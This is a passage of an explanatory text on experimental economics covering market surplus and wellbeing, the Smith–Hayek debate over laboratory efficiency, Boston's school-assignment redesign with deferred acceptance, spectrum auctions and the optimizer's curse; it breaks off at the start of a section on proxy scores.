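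Traders in such markets usually don't know how uneven the division is. Hiding everyone else's payoffs helps the experimenter keep control, because a seller who knew that the buyer was making $1.15 might refuse to sell for 5 cents, and a generous buyer might offer more. When Smith let traders see one another's payoffs, prices approached equilibrium more slowly. But hiding payoffs also removes concerns about fairness that people have in many real markets. Workers negotiating their pay, for example, may know how much profit their employer made.

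These concerns don't necessarily prevent many trades. In the harmless markets that Sutter and colleagues ran, both sides knew they were dividing €21.40, and in some, one side outnumbered the other by six to four. People still made at least about 98% of the possible trades.

### Dollars and wellbeing

Outside the laboratory, the nearest thing to a buyer's assigned value is willingness to pay, the most someone would pay for something. This depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want it. Bartling, Valero and Weber, for example, found that people bought more socially responsible products in a laboratory market when the experimenters raised their incomes.

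Suppose two people want the last dose of a medicine. One has a mild illness and would pay 10 to recover sooner. The other is seriously ill but can raise only 8. The surplus is larger if the first person gets the dose, but the second person would probably benefit more.

More generally, let Δᵢ be person *i*'s gain or loss in dollars, and let λᵢ be the amount that one more dollar adds to that person's wellbeing. For small changes,

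change in surplus = ΣΔᵢ

change in total wellbeing ≈ ΣλᵢΔᵢ.

The first sum is a reliable guide to the second only if λ is about the same for everyone, or if gains and losses are unrelated to income. Economists usually assume that λ falls as people get richer. For example, if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, λ is 1 divided by income, and a dollar adds five times as much wellbeing for someone on $20,000 a year as for someone on $100,000. A change that gives the richer person $10 and costs the poorer one $6 raises the surplus by $4 but lowers total wellbeing, since 10/100,000 − 6/20,000 = −0.0002.

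Economists count every dollar of surplus the same, largely because they have no agreed way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests that seemed to make the comparison unnecessary. In Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off.

In the previous section's example, three pairs bargained separately. Moving them to a single price of 6 raises efficiency from 83% to 100%. The buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 each gain 2.50. The buyer at 5 and the seller at 7 no longer trade, so each loses the 1.50 they had been making. The winners could pay the losers 3 in total and still keep 2, so the change passes the test.

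The test doesn't require the winners to actually compensate the losers. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate them was a political question, which economists could not settle. The economist Amartya Sen objected in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) that such tests are either redundant or unconvincing. If the winners do pay, everyone is at least as well off as before and no special test is needed. If they don't, the losers are still worse off, even though the winners could have compensated them.

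The standard defence of surplus is that markets and regulations should make the total as large as possible, and governments can then redistribute it through taxes and benefits. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out a well-known version in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). They argue that any rule that takes money from richer people reduces their reward for earning more, but rules other than taxes also distort whatever they regulate. A cap on rents, for example, may help poor tenants but discourage people from letting out rooms, whereas a cash benefit helps the same tenants without discouraging letting.

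This is a good argument for choosing cash over a rent cap when both are available, but a much weaker one for ignoring distribution when no one is going to pay the cash. In his tax sessions, Plott gave each student the amount theory predicted they would lose from the tax, plus an equal share of the predicted gain. A government doesn't know everyone's values and costs as he did, so it has to tax things it can see, such as income, which discourages some work and uses up part of the surplus. It may also decide not to compensate anyone, in which case the losers stay worse off however large the surplus is.

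## Whether laboratory efficiency can justify markets

Vernon Smith and Friedrich Hayek both wanted societies to rely heavily on markets, but they disagreed about whether laboratory markets could help show why. Smith thought his experiments confirmed Hayek's most important idea, while Hayek thought such experiments would hardly be worth running.

The idea is that prices let people benefit from one another's knowledge, even though no planner could collect it all. A farmer knows the soil in a particular field, for example, and a shopkeeper knows what the neighbours buy. If a mine closes and copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and builders a thousand miles away use less copper without hearing about the mine.

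### The Hayek hypothesis

In *Hayek and Experimental Economics* (Smith, 2005), a talk to the Austrian legislature, Smith recalled that he ran his first classroom market because he couldn't explain to students how supply and demand related to what real traders do. The textbook prediction was far more accurate than he expected. He studied Hayek seriously only after years of watching people trade in the laboratory, so he had not set out to test Hayek's ideas.

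Smith later gave the name "Hayek hypothesis" to the claim that a market can reach efficient, competitive outcomes even if each trader knows only their own values or costs, provided they follow rules such as those of the double auction. The rival "complete knowledge hypothesis", which he attributed to many economists and game theorists, was that traders must foresee supply and demand perfectly. *Method in Experiment* (Smith, 2002) reports that the experiments supported the Hayek hypothesis. Complete information was unnecessary, and in eight experiments it slowed the approach to equilibrium. In his Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics* (Smith, 2002), he added that three or four buyers and as many sellers were enough in a wide range of markets, and the traders did not need to be economically sophisticated.

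Hayek had considered experiments like these in a 1968 lecture in Kiel, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He accepted that one could check the theory of competition in an artificial situation where the observer knew all the facts in advance, but he thought the result would be "of little interest" and probably not worth the cost.

His reason was that people hold contests to find something out. An examination or a poetry competition would be absurd if everyone already knew who would win. Similarly, competition between firms reveals what people want, how scarce it is and who can supply it most cheaply. If no one knows these facts beforehand, no one can tell how many of them competition has missed. The largest possible surplus, which is the denominator in the efficiency formula, is therefore unknown, and efficiency can't be calculated. Hayek thought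 one could only compare societies that used competition with societies that didn't, and he was sure that, historically, those with competition had done better.

Smith found it "astounding" that a thinker as profound as Hayek could describe the experiment and miss its value. He was quoting an older translation, in which Hayek calls the experiment "of no practical value". That is easier to refute than the newer translation's "of little interest", because economists have used laboratories to test auction rules before anyone adopts them. Smith's main point, that an experimenter can know every value and cost without telling the traders, holds under either translation.

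A mountain rescue team might test its search methods by hiding a dummy on a hillside. The organisers have to know where the dummy is to judge the search, but their knowledge doesn't help the searchers. Hayek was therefore wrong if he meant that the observer's knowledge makes the test empty. But the searchers know they are looking for a dummy, so we learn much less from the exercise about how they would do if no one could tell them what was worth finding.

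### Facts no one can know and facts no one needs to know

Irwin and Yuengert (2016), in *The Laboratory as a Discovery Process?*, noticed that Smith's description of Hayek's idea changes within a few paragraphs. Smith begins with information that no single mind "possesses, or can ever have knowledge of". He then says that no one needs to know what each trader knows. By the time he states the Hayek hypothesis, he requires only that traders keep their own numbers private, and he has added that the outcome is efficient.

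The same thing happens in the talk to the Austrian legislature. Smith first credits Hayek with seeing that no one can ever have all of society's knowledge. He then describes his classroom market, in which the information was not given "to any one mind in that world". None of the 22 students had all the information, but Smith did, because he had written all 22 numbers himself.

The difference matters for the argument about planning. A planner cannot do what a market does if no one can know the facts, but could still do the job, though perhaps unnecessarily, if the market works without anyone knowing them. Smith's experiments support only the claim that no one needs to know the facts, because each experiment includes someone who could do the planner's job perfectly. A prominent theorist once told Smith that if he knew the best allocation, he didn't need a market and could just impose it. Smith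 felt "like an anthropologist on Mars" and replied that such knowledge is never available outside the laboratory. He may well be right, but he brought that belief to the experiments and could not have learned it from them.

Irwin and Yuengert think Hayek would have thought the theorist's remark confirmed his fears. Hayek complained that economists' models assume complete information about tastes, goods and technology, which makes it look as if a planner could calculate the answer.

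Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest an experiment that might come closer to Hayek's concern. Hayek thought it unfair to judge markets against an ideal that no known method can reach, as we do when we use an efficiency score, and wanted to compare them with the other methods available. In the proposed experiment, a committee would set prices in the laboratory, and the experimenter would vary what its members know and how they are rewarded. This could show whether a market does better than a poorly informed committee. However, the experimenter would still have to decide how much the committee knows, and the dispute about planning is largely about how much a real planner could find out.

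### Irwin and Yuengert's argument

Irwin and Yuengert think Hayek had deeper reasons for his dismissal than a failure to appreciate a new method. Their reconstruction comes to this:

1. To calculate efficiency, an experimenter must specify in advance what goods exist, what people can produce and how much each person values each good.
2. Outside the laboratory, competition helps people to discover or develop these things, and this is a main reason for having it.
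3. A laboratory efficiency score therefore leaves out a main reason for having competition (from 1 and 2).
4. What people want also changes as they trade.
5. An outcome may then be good by people's earlier preferences and bad by their later ones, and efficiency cannot settle which to use.
6. Efficiency is therefore an unreliable standard for judging markets over time (from 4 and 5).
7. So high efficiency in the laboratory does little to show that a society should rely on markets (from 3 and 6).

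This is an objection to the construct validity of the score.

The first premise follows from the formula. Experimenters can leave traders more to discover, but they still need to know the answer themselves. Smith describes experiments in which people can produce two goods, such as corn and hogs, and find out for themselves that they do better by specialising and trading. Even there, the experimenter decides in advance how good each person is at producing each.

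The earlier example, in which buyers valued a unit at 10, 8 and 5 and sellers had costs of 2, 4 and 7, can show what this leaves out. Suppose a method that no one has thought of yet would lower every seller's cost by 1. One market never finds it but makes the two best trades, for a surplus of 12 out of a known maximum of 12, or a score of 100%. Another market finds the method but also makes a wasteful third trade. Its surplus is (10 + 8 + 5) − (1 + 3 + 6) = 13 out of a possible 14, a score of 93%. The second market produces more surplus but has the lower score. An experimenter who knew about the method could correct this by dividing both results by 14, which would reduce the first market's score to 86%. That correction isn't available outside the laboratory, because no one knows which methods remain undiscovered.

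Smith's own account of American airlines illustrates the second premise. After the government stopped controlling routes, the airlines reorganised their flights around hubs. According to Smith, no one had predicted this, and surveys of passengers or managers in 1978 could not have revealed it. Passengers cared a great deal about frequent departures, but they didn't know this until airlines offered them the choice. Smith suggests that experiments could now examine whether hubs would have survived if airports had charged more for runway slots at busy times. But someone designing that experiment in 1977 would have had to specify how much passengers valued frequent flights before anyone knew that they did.

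The premise has less force when there is little to discover. At a fish market, buyers and sellers usually know the product and roughly what they want it for, and the main task is to get the fish to the right people before it spoils. A double auction experiment is a reasonable model of that task, but a poor one of an industry in which firms compete by inventing things.

Discovery isn't always good. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) disputes Hayek's conclusion on the ground that innovation has unpredictable consequences, so its effect on the common good is ambiguous. For example, a firm may discover a cheaper process that pollutes a river. Counting inventions instead of measuring surplus would therefore replace one proxy with another.

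### When preferences change

Suppose there is one place left on a sailing course. Ann would pay 10 for it and Bob would pay 6, so Ann gets the place. By the end of the course, Ann has lost interest in sailing and thinks the place was worth 4, while Bob has become keen and would have paid 9. The outcome was 100% efficient by their earlier preferences (10 ÷ 10) but 44% efficient by their later ones (4 ÷ 9). They can't trade the place now because the course is over.

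It seems right to count the later preferences if Ann discovered that she gets seasick, because she now knows what sailing is like. That reason is less convincing if Bob's enthusiasm came from an advertising campaign, or if Ann came to dislike sailing only because her friends did. Irwin and Yuengert ask whether some third set of preferences should decide, and note that philosophers disagree about whether any such set could provide a stable standard.

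The problem grows over longer periods. Hayek imagined how a medieval person would see the modern world, with its different goods, customs and ideas of what makes a life good. He said that whether such changes leave people better off was probably unanswerable, and that the answer did not matter. Someone with that view seems unlikely to have cared much about an efficiency score.

Experimenters know about this difficulty, which is why Al-Ubaydli and colleagues call the hypotheses they test "Smithian interpretations of Hayek". Like Smith, they think much of what Hayek said about markets still applies when values are fixed. That is reasonable for his claims about prices and scattered information, but it doesn't help decide whose preferences should count, because experiments with fixed values don't address that question.

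Irwin and Yuengert's explanation of Hayek's dismissal is plausible, but his text also supports a simpler one. They take "of little interest" to mean of little use in arguing for markets. In the lecture, Hayek uses the phrase while discussing whether anyone can verify the theory of competition, and in the next sentence he says it is impossible to measure what competition has failed to discover. He doesn't mention changing preferences in that passage, and Irwin and Yuengert take most of their evidence about preferences from his books.

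In the same lecture, Hayek also objected that a firm or a household can rank its aims, but a market serves people with different and often conflicting aims, so there is no common scale on which to add up the results. Calculating the surplus requires such a scale. Laboratories have one because everyone there wants money and the experimenter has decided how they can earn it. Hayek also admitted that markets do not generally satisfy the needs most people consider important before the less important ones, and thought this was a major reason why people rebel against markets.

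### What simple experiments are good for

Smith gave a strong answer to the charge that his markets were too simple in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980). He pointed out that experiments are normally as rich as the theories they test. If a theory doesn't mention advertising or changing tastes, its supporters can't complain when an experiment leaves them out. A general theory of markets should hold in a simple market, where its assumptions come closest to being true. If it fails there, people have less reason to trust it in a complicated one.

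The economist Kenneth Arrow predicted that when demand keeps rising, the price will always stay below the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand. Smith ran two double auctions, with 27 and 47 people, in which he raised the buyers' values from period to period without telling anyone. At first, most prices were at or below the equilibrium, as Arrow's model predicted. But people got used to rising prices, and sellers began to ask for more. By the fifth period of one market, only one trade took place below the equilibrium price, and by the sixth period of the other, only three of thirteen did.

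Two markets can't settle the matter. A failed prediction is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't always mean that the theory is wrong, because the instructions may have been unclear or the rewards too small. Smith argued that good experimenters respond to a surprising result by checking for such flaws and running more experiments, instead of declaring the theory false.

Passing the test proves less than failing it because, as Smith also pointed out, observations that follow from a theory don't prove it. If Hayek was right about prices, we would expect high efficiency, but Gode and Sunder also got high efficiency from programs that bid at random without ever trading at a loss.

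Screening theories is still valuable because economists rarely discard them. In *Markets as Economizers of Information* (Smith, 1991), an essay on the Hayek hypothesis, Smith complained that economists keep adding theories and only occasionally replace one. His examples included the untested theorem that markets fail when trades affect outsiders. Plott's experiments then confirmed it, which suggests that the experimental method isn't biased in favour of markets.

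The experimenters chose the values and costs, which determine the best possible outcome, but they did not build in the results, because the traders could fall well short of that outcome. Chamberlin published the first paper about market experiments in economics in 1948 and, according to *Reflections on Human Action after 50 Years* (Smith, 1999), thought he had shown that the theory of competitive markets does not work.

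Changing who makes the decisions can also change the outcome. In his Nobel lecture, Smith describes a wholesale electricity experiment in which five people sold power. When computerised buyers revealed their full demand, prices were far above the competitive level and very volatile. When four people bought the power instead and could bid strategically, prices came close to the competitive level and barely fluctuated, even though the buyers could cut only 16% of peak demand. This comparison of two ways of organising a market is informative even without assuming that markets are good.

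Smith proposed that such findings should hold outside the laboratory wherever conditions are similar, and thought field evidence had to decide whether they do. List's results from conventions support this proposal, but Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people from rural African villages, who had little experience of markets, traded in a double auction. They realised smaller gains from trade, and prices did not converge.

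These experiments therefore support one part of the case for markets. They make it hard to maintain that trade among poorly informed people must be chaotic or needs someone in charge. Anyone who opposed markets only for that reason should change their mind, but someone who opposes a particular market for another reason need not. Santos and Rodrigues (2013), in *Neoliberalism in the Laboratory?*, complain that market experimenters avoid asking whose interests a market favours. They criticise the economist Alvin Roth for treating public objections to the sale of kidneys as a constraint on market design instead of asking whether the objections are justified. Efficient trading by students with cards does not show whose interests a market favours or whether objections to it are justified.

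Smith was usually careful about what to recommend. He told the Austrian legislators that it was not enough to say "let the market do it", and that one should test a set of rules, modify it and adapt it further in the field. But Irwin and Yuengert think he uses efficiency both as evidence that undesigned order can serve people's purposes and as a reason to rely on such order. They don't accuse him of confusing the two, but they argue that Hayek needed different reasons for relying on undesigned order.

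### Reasons other than efficiency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Markets* distinguishes two ways to justify markets. One is to argue from rights that people have whatever the consequences, such as a right to do what they like with their property. On that view, a market that was 40% efficient would be as legitimate as one that was 95% efficient. But some people can starve under strict property rights, and a defender who makes an exception for those people has accepted that consequences matter too.

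The other way to justify markets is to argue from consequences. According to Irwin and Yuengert, Hayek did this, but the consequences he had in mind were survival and the freedom to pursue one's own ends.

Hayek argued that billions of people depend on the market order for their survival and that no known substitute could support them. Evidence for this would have to come from food supplies, death rates and living standards under different economic systems. No laboratory can provide it, and historical comparisons are difficult because countries differ in many other ways. Even if Hayek was right, his argument counts mainly against abolishing markets. A country can cap rents or run its own railways without risking famine, and Irwin and Yuengert note that some people would accept a smaller population or a lower standard of living for other goals. Hayek did not claim that the customs that support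 large populations make people happy.

He also valued people's freedom to use their intelligence in pursuit of their own purposes, whatever those were. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek said it made sense to give "any randomly selected individual" the best possible prospects of achieving their goals. If person *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of doing so, and there are *n* people, a randomly chosen person's chance is

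(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*) ÷ *n*.

A test would have to estimate these probabilities under different institutions by finding out what people were trying to do and whether they succeeded. Hayek's standard averages over people, although it doesn't require adding up the value of different goals. Suppose a reform raises 90 people's chances of success from 50% to 60% and lowers ten others' chances from 50% to zero. The average rises to 54%, but the ten have good reason to object.

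People also disagree about what freedom means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether only state coercion should count as a limit on freedom, or also the obstacles created by many anonymous decisions in a market. Someone who has lost their job and can't afford to move is free if only state coercion counts, but perhaps not if market obstacles count too. Irwin and Yuengert report that Hayek valued freedom as a means, because it makes a society adaptable, so it cannot easily serve as his ultimate standard.

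### Opportunities and capabilities

The economist Robert Sugden's opportunity criterion can be applied without knowing what people really want. Irwin and Yuengert discuss it as a possible fit for Hayek's views because it doesn't require people to have consistent or stable preferences. Sugden treats people as responsible for their own choices, and responsibility requires opportunity. If a change lets a person keep every option they had and adds at least one more, they have more opportunity, even if their preferences are confused or will be different tomorrow.

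To apply this, a researcher would have to record the options people had as well as the ones they took. Laboratory markets suit this quite well, because the bids and offers open at any moment show what trades each person could have made.

But the criterion often cannot rank two situations. In the earlier example of three pairs who bargained separately, the buyer at 10 paid 8.50 and the buyer at 5 paid 3.50. Suppose these were the only offers they had. A single price of 6 would give the buyer at 10 more opportunity, since anyone who can buy for 6 could also choose to pay 8.50, but it would give the buyer at 5 less. Efficiency would rise from 83% to 100%, but the opportunity criterion could not rank the two situations without weighing one person's options against another's. That would require deciding how much each option is worth, which the criterion was meant to avoid.

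Irwin and Yuengert doubt whether Hayek could have accepted Sugden's starting point. Hayek treated responsibility as a useful convention, because people tend to behave better when they expect others to hold them responsible. The criterion therefore fits awkwardly into Hayek's theory, but that is no objection to the criterion itself.

In his capability approach, Amartya Sen assesses how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning their ability to achieve things they have reason to value, such as good health or an education. Two people may have the same income and live on the same bus route, but if one uses a wheelchair and the bus has no ramp, only the other can ride it to work. This approach would also give more weight than the surplus does to the seriously ill person who could raise only 8 for the last dose of medicine, because without the dose they lose the ability to live a healthy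 life.

A test of capabilities would need information about people's health, education, disabilities and surroundings. A standard laboratory market can't supply this. The good traded there is imaginary, so owning it only lets people collect money from the experimenter.

Because the capability approach counts what people have reason to value, it can give less weight to choices they make out of habit or ignorance. Sugden considers this too demanding, since many people act on preferences that are incoherent or unstable. Hayek would have objected for a different reason. He thought human reason was a product of evolution and changed along with people's values, so it could not provide a fixed standard for judging the process that shaped it. Sen answered in an essay on Darwinian ideas of progress that whatever reason evolved for, "we can use it as we like." This is a good reply to Hayek, because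 the origin of an ability doesn't determine what people can do with it. But it doesn't resolve Sugden's objection or settle who should decide which capabilities matter most when a policy improves some and damages others.

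## When a tested property becomes a public system's objective

Nothing outside the classroom depended on how well Smith's students traded, but a laboratory experiment was part of the case for changing how Boston assigned children to public schools. The Boston School Committee made the change in July 2005. School places have no price, so the experiment had no buyers or sellers. But the experimenters borrowed Smith's method by paying volunteers different amounts for places at different schools. They could then score each assignment procedure by what the volunteers earned.

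### Why families hid their first choice

Boston families listed up to five schools in order of preference. The district ranked pupils by priority at each school. Those who already attended the school, or one that fed into it, came first, followed by those with a sibling there. For half of the places, living within walking distance also raised a pupil's priority. The district broke ties by lottery.

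The district then filled places in rounds. In the first round, each school took the pupils who had listed it first, in order of priority, until it was full or had taken them all. In the second round, the district looked at the second choices of everyone still without a place, and so on. Because every place was final, a child who missed out on a popular first choice might find their second choice already full of pupils with lower priority who had listed it first.

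Suppose three schools, Oak, Elm and Ash, have one place each. Maya prefers Elm, then Oak, then Ash. Leo and Nina both prefer Oak, then Elm, then Ash. At Oak, Maya has the highest priority, then Nina, then Leo. At Elm, the order is Leo, Maya, Nina. If everyone lists the schools honestly, Maya gets Elm and Nina gets Oak in the first round. Leo has the highest priority at Elm but listed it second, so he ends up at Ash. He could have had Elm by listing it first.

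Boston's guide for parents advised them to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance of their "first choice". Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) also quote the minutes of a parents' group that passed on similar tips, in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*. These economists, who advised the city on changing the mechanism, found that many children who got none of the schools on their list could have got one if their families had ranked the same schools differently.

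### Deferred acceptance

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had published an alternative in 1962, called deferred acceptance, in which no place is final until the end. With the same three pupils and honest lists, it works like this:

1. Maya applies to Elm, and Leo and Nina apply to Oak. Oak keeps Nina for now and turns Leo away.
2. Leo applies to Elm. He has higher priority there than Maya, so Elm keeps him and turns her away.
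3. Maya applies to Oak. She has higher priority there than Nina, so Nina loses her place.
4. Nina applies to Elm, which keeps Leo.
5. Nina applies to Ash. Everyone now has a place, and the places become final.

Under deferred acceptance, pupils rejected by a popular school keep their full priority at the next school on their list. The procedure is strategy-proof, meaning that no one can get a better place by listing schools dishonestly, whatever other families do. It also prevents justified envy, which arises when a pupil would rather be at a school that has admitted someone with lower priority there.

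This protection prevents a swap that Maya and Leo both want, since each prefers the other's place. The swap would leave Nina at Ash, so the result without it is not Pareto efficient, meaning that someone could gain without anyone else losing. But the swap would put Leo at Oak, which Nina wanted and where she has higher priority. Top trading cycles, another strategy-proof procedure, would let Maya and Leo trade their priorities, leaving Nina with justified envy. No procedure can always avoid both justified envy and Pareto inefficiency.

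The results also depend on who plays safe by listing first the school where they have the highest priority:

| Procedure and lists | Maya | Leo | Nina | Got the school they listed first | Got the school they wanted most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old procedure, all honest | Elm | Ash | Oak | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Old procedure, Leo plays safe | Ash | Elm | Oak | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Old procedure, Leo and Maya play safe | Oak | Elm | Ash | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
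| Deferred acceptance, all honest | Oak | Elm | Ash | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The last two rows are the same assignment. Under the old procedure, the district could announce that two thirds of pupils had got their first choice, but under deferred acceptance it would have to announce that none had. School districts often advertised this figure. Featherstone and Niederle (2016) presume that the old procedure was popular because it gets as many pupils as possible into the school they list first. The figure is the worst proxy for giving families what they want when families have the most reason to list a safer school first instead of the one they prefer.

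### The laboratory comparison

*School choice* (Chen and Sönmez, 2006) compared the procedures in an experiment with 432 students at the University of Michigan. In each session, 36 students competed for 36 places at seven schools, and each had priority at one local school. Students knew what each school would pay them but not what it would pay anyone else, and each filled in a single list of schools.

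In one version, designed to resemble a real city, students earned $16 for a place at their first-choice school and $2 for their last choice, and most wanted the same two small schools. In the other, payments were set at random, so fewer students wanted the same places. Efficiency here is the average payment divided by what students would earn if they took turns, in random order, choosing the best place left.

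| Version and procedure | Honest lists | Average payment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, old procedure | 13.9% | $11.15 | 91% |
| Realistic, deferred acceptance | 72.2% | $11.71 | 96% |
| Realistic, top trading cycles | 50.0% | $11.41 | 93% |
| Random, old procedure | 27.8% | $12.84 | 92% |
| Random, deferred acceptance | 55.6% | $12.79 | 91% |
| Random, top trading cycles | 43.1% | $12.35 | 88% |

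Unlike the efficiency score of a double auction, this score can exceed 100%, because its benchmark, taking turns, doesn't always produce the highest total. If everyone had ranked honestly in the realistic version, students would have earned an average of $12.55 under the old procedure, which is 102% of the benchmark and more than under either rival. Strategic ranking cost students about $1.40 each under the old procedure and about 37 cents under deferred acceptance.

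Chen and Sönmez had set the payments, so they knew which school each student wanted most and could check the figure that districts advertised, the share of students placed in their first choice. In nearby Cambridge, which used the same kind of procedure, that share was 75%. In the laboratory, 70.8% of students under the old procedure got the school they had listed first, but only 28.5% got the one they wanted most. Under deferred acceptance, fewer got the school they had listed first (51.4%) and more got the one they wanted most (35.4%). A district that chose between the two by the advertised figure would have picked the procedure that gave fewer students the school they wanted most.

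The efficiency results are less secure. Chen and Sönmez ran only two sessions of each combination, so they estimated the averages by regrouping the students' lists into thousands of imaginary sessions. Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2009), in *A Comment On*, increased the number of regroupings and found that no procedure was significantly more efficient than the others. Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School choice under complete information*, later found that top trading cycles performed best on both honesty and efficiency when students had complete information.

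The measured rate of honesty under the old procedure may be slightly too low, because a student's whole list usually had to match their true preferences to count as honest. Under the other two procedures, only the part down to their local school had to match. But later experiments have repeatedly found that people misreport much more under the old procedure than under deferred acceptance, so that result is fairly safe.

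### From the experiment to the vote

In October 2003, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues presented Boston's school officials with the laboratory results, theory, and the history of similar procedures for placing British doctors. The officials accepted that families might be ranking schools strategically, but wanted evidence from Boston itself and supplied the data. The economists found patterns consistent with this, but could not calculate how much efficiency the city was losing because no one knew which schools families really wanted.

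They could still prove that deferred acceptance was strategy-proof, since the proof doesn't depend on what any family wants. They also argued that the old procedure was unfair, because parents who understood the rules could gain at the expense of parents who simply listed the schools they liked. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues describe this argument as critical to the decision. The superintendent recommended a strategy-proof procedure in May 2005, and in July the committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance.

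But strategy-proof rules don't guarantee honest lists. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports the first laboratory experiment on school choice with parents. It had 324 participants, and those who got their top school were paid £55. Only 26% of parents ranked the schools honestly under deferred acceptance, about the same as under two procedures that are not strategy-proof (29% and 23%). Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain this, because 88% of participants passed a quiz on the rules. In previous experiments, the share of honest rankings under deferred acceptance ranged from 16% to over 90%, so the figure depends heavily on the experiment's design.

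The parents who misreported their preferences under deferred acceptance never got a better place by doing so, and usually got the same place they would have got by telling the truth. The city's reason for choosing it therefore still holds in a weaker form, because parents may keep trying to outwit the system but rarely hurt themselves. The drawback was that none of the assignments deferred acceptance produced was Pareto-efficient.

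### Hitzig's normative gap

Much of Boston's decades-long argument over school assignment was about race. In 1974 a federal court found that the city had segregated its schools, and children were then bused to schools in other neighbourhoods. According to Harvard Magazine's *Economists debate the merits of school choice* (2016), the busing plan was very successful at moving pupils across the city, but its effect on their education is harder to measure. The magazine also reports mixed evidence on whether letting families choose, which is meant to equalise access to education, works better than sending children to neighbourhood schools.

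Hitzig (2019), in *The normative gap*, argues that the economists' objectives in the redesign were formal properties such as strategy-proofness, whereas policymakers' concerns included racial and distributive justice. Hitzig draws on political philosophy's distinction between ideal theory, which concerns what justice requires when people and institutions comply with it, and non-ideal theory, which concerns what to do about existing injustice. A procedure can put an elaborate ideal theory into practice in a city that is still unjust.

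The three pupils illustrate the gap. Suppose Oak is the best school and is in an expensive neighbourhood where Maya and Nina live. Leo's parents can't afford to live there, so he has the lowest priority at Oak. He may envy Maya's place, but his envy doesn't count as "justified", because that term refers only to the priorities, not to whether they are fair. Someone also has to go to Ash, because a new assignment procedure doesn't create places at good schools.

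Hitzig adds that such designs may make it harder for people to criticise a policy, and calls them a potential "technology of depoliticization". Suppose Leo's parents complained about who gets priority and why one school is so much better than another. An official could truthfully reply that no one can gain by ranking schools strategically and that the district respected everyone's priority, but this would not address their complaint. Finding out whether the design has made criticism harder in Boston would require comparing the objections that parents raised before and after 2005.

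A city can keep the formal properties without accepting unfair priorities. Deferred acceptance works with any set of priorities, so a committee could favour children from poor neighbourhoods, or even give Leo the highest priority at Oak, without changing the procedure. The danger is that people treat the assignment problem as solved once the procedure has the properties that economists can prove.

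### Li's division of labour

*Ethics and Market Design* (Li, 2017) defends a more limited role for economists. They can work out a design's consequences and describe the morally important features of the design and its consequences, such as efficiency, fairness and respect for privacy. Li would leave the overall verdict on whether to adopt the design to policymakers, ethicists and the people affected, because economists have no special expertise in settling ethical disputes and their findings are more useful if people with different values can trust them.

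Economists can still correct a mistaken moral demand. For example, no procedure can always avoid both justified envy and inefficiency, so a city can't have a duty to do so, even if a policymaker thinks it does.

The 2026 experiment with parents provides the kind of information Li has in mind. One of its procedures ignored priorities and minimised the sum of the ranks of the schools people got, with 1 for a first choice and 7 for a last. The average rank was 2.35, compared with 2.84 under deferred acceptance, and the worst-off person in each group did better too, at 5.86 instead of 6.80. But half of the participants had justified envy. People might disagree about whether that is acceptable, depending on how much they care about the worst-off and whether they think the priorities are fair, and the experiment can't settle that disagreement.

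Li's proposal works only if *g* includes the things people disagree about. Chen and Sönmez reported honesty and earnings, and the theory covered envy and Pareto efficiency. A committee worried about segregation would have learned nothing about it from any of these. Li warns that designers without explicit ethical criteria will fall back on familiar ones, such as revenue or Pareto efficiency, and that economists don't yet know how to state some of the features that matter. Li thus concedes much of Hitzig's point. A committee that makes the final decision has limited control if economists have already chosen what to measure.

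### Auctions for radio spectrum

Economists have also used laboratories as test beds for auctions of telecom licences. Guala (2007), in *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics*, contrasts researchers who run experiments to test theories with "builders", who use them to develop new institutions. A builder can keep everyone's assigned values the same, change the rules of the market and see which rules produce a desirable result. Guala notes that someone must first define "desirable" precisely.

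Ken Binmore and Paul Klemperer designed the British auctions of 3G mobile phone licences, which Guala calls "widely acclaimed". The auctions raised £22.5 billion, about 2.5% of GDP. But raising revenue is a different objective from efficiency, which requires each licence to go to the company that values it most. Suppose one company values a licence at £10 billion and another at £6 billion. If they bid openly against each other, the first should win for slightly over £6 billion. With a minimum price of £9 billion, the same company would win and the government would raise nearly £3 billion more. But if the first company valued the licence at only £8 billion, no one would buy it at that minimum price.

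Li counts the prices customers later pay for calls among the consequences of a spectrum auction, but neither revenue nor efficiency in this sense accounts for those prices. A government could therefore raise a record sum by selling licences to the companies that value them most and still leave its citizens with expensive calls.

Guala's most extreme example is a Pentagon plan for an online market in which anonymous traders would have bet on terrorist attacks. The idea came from markets such as the Iowa Electronic Markets, which had predicted American presidential elections more accurately than polls. In July 2003 two senators denounced the plan as "morally repugnant" and "grotesque", and the government soon withdrew it. The senators objected to letting people profit from attacks, and that objection would have applied even if the market's predictions had been perfect.

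## Why selecting the highest scores overstates the goal

A committee that scores several school-assignment procedures and adopts the winner will probably be disappointed by it, even if nobody has tried to influence the scores, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, although the option it describes is worth 0.

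### How much of a high score is luck

As before, an option's proxy score *M* is its goal value *G* plus an error *ξ* (the Greek letter xi), so *M* = *G* + *ξ*.

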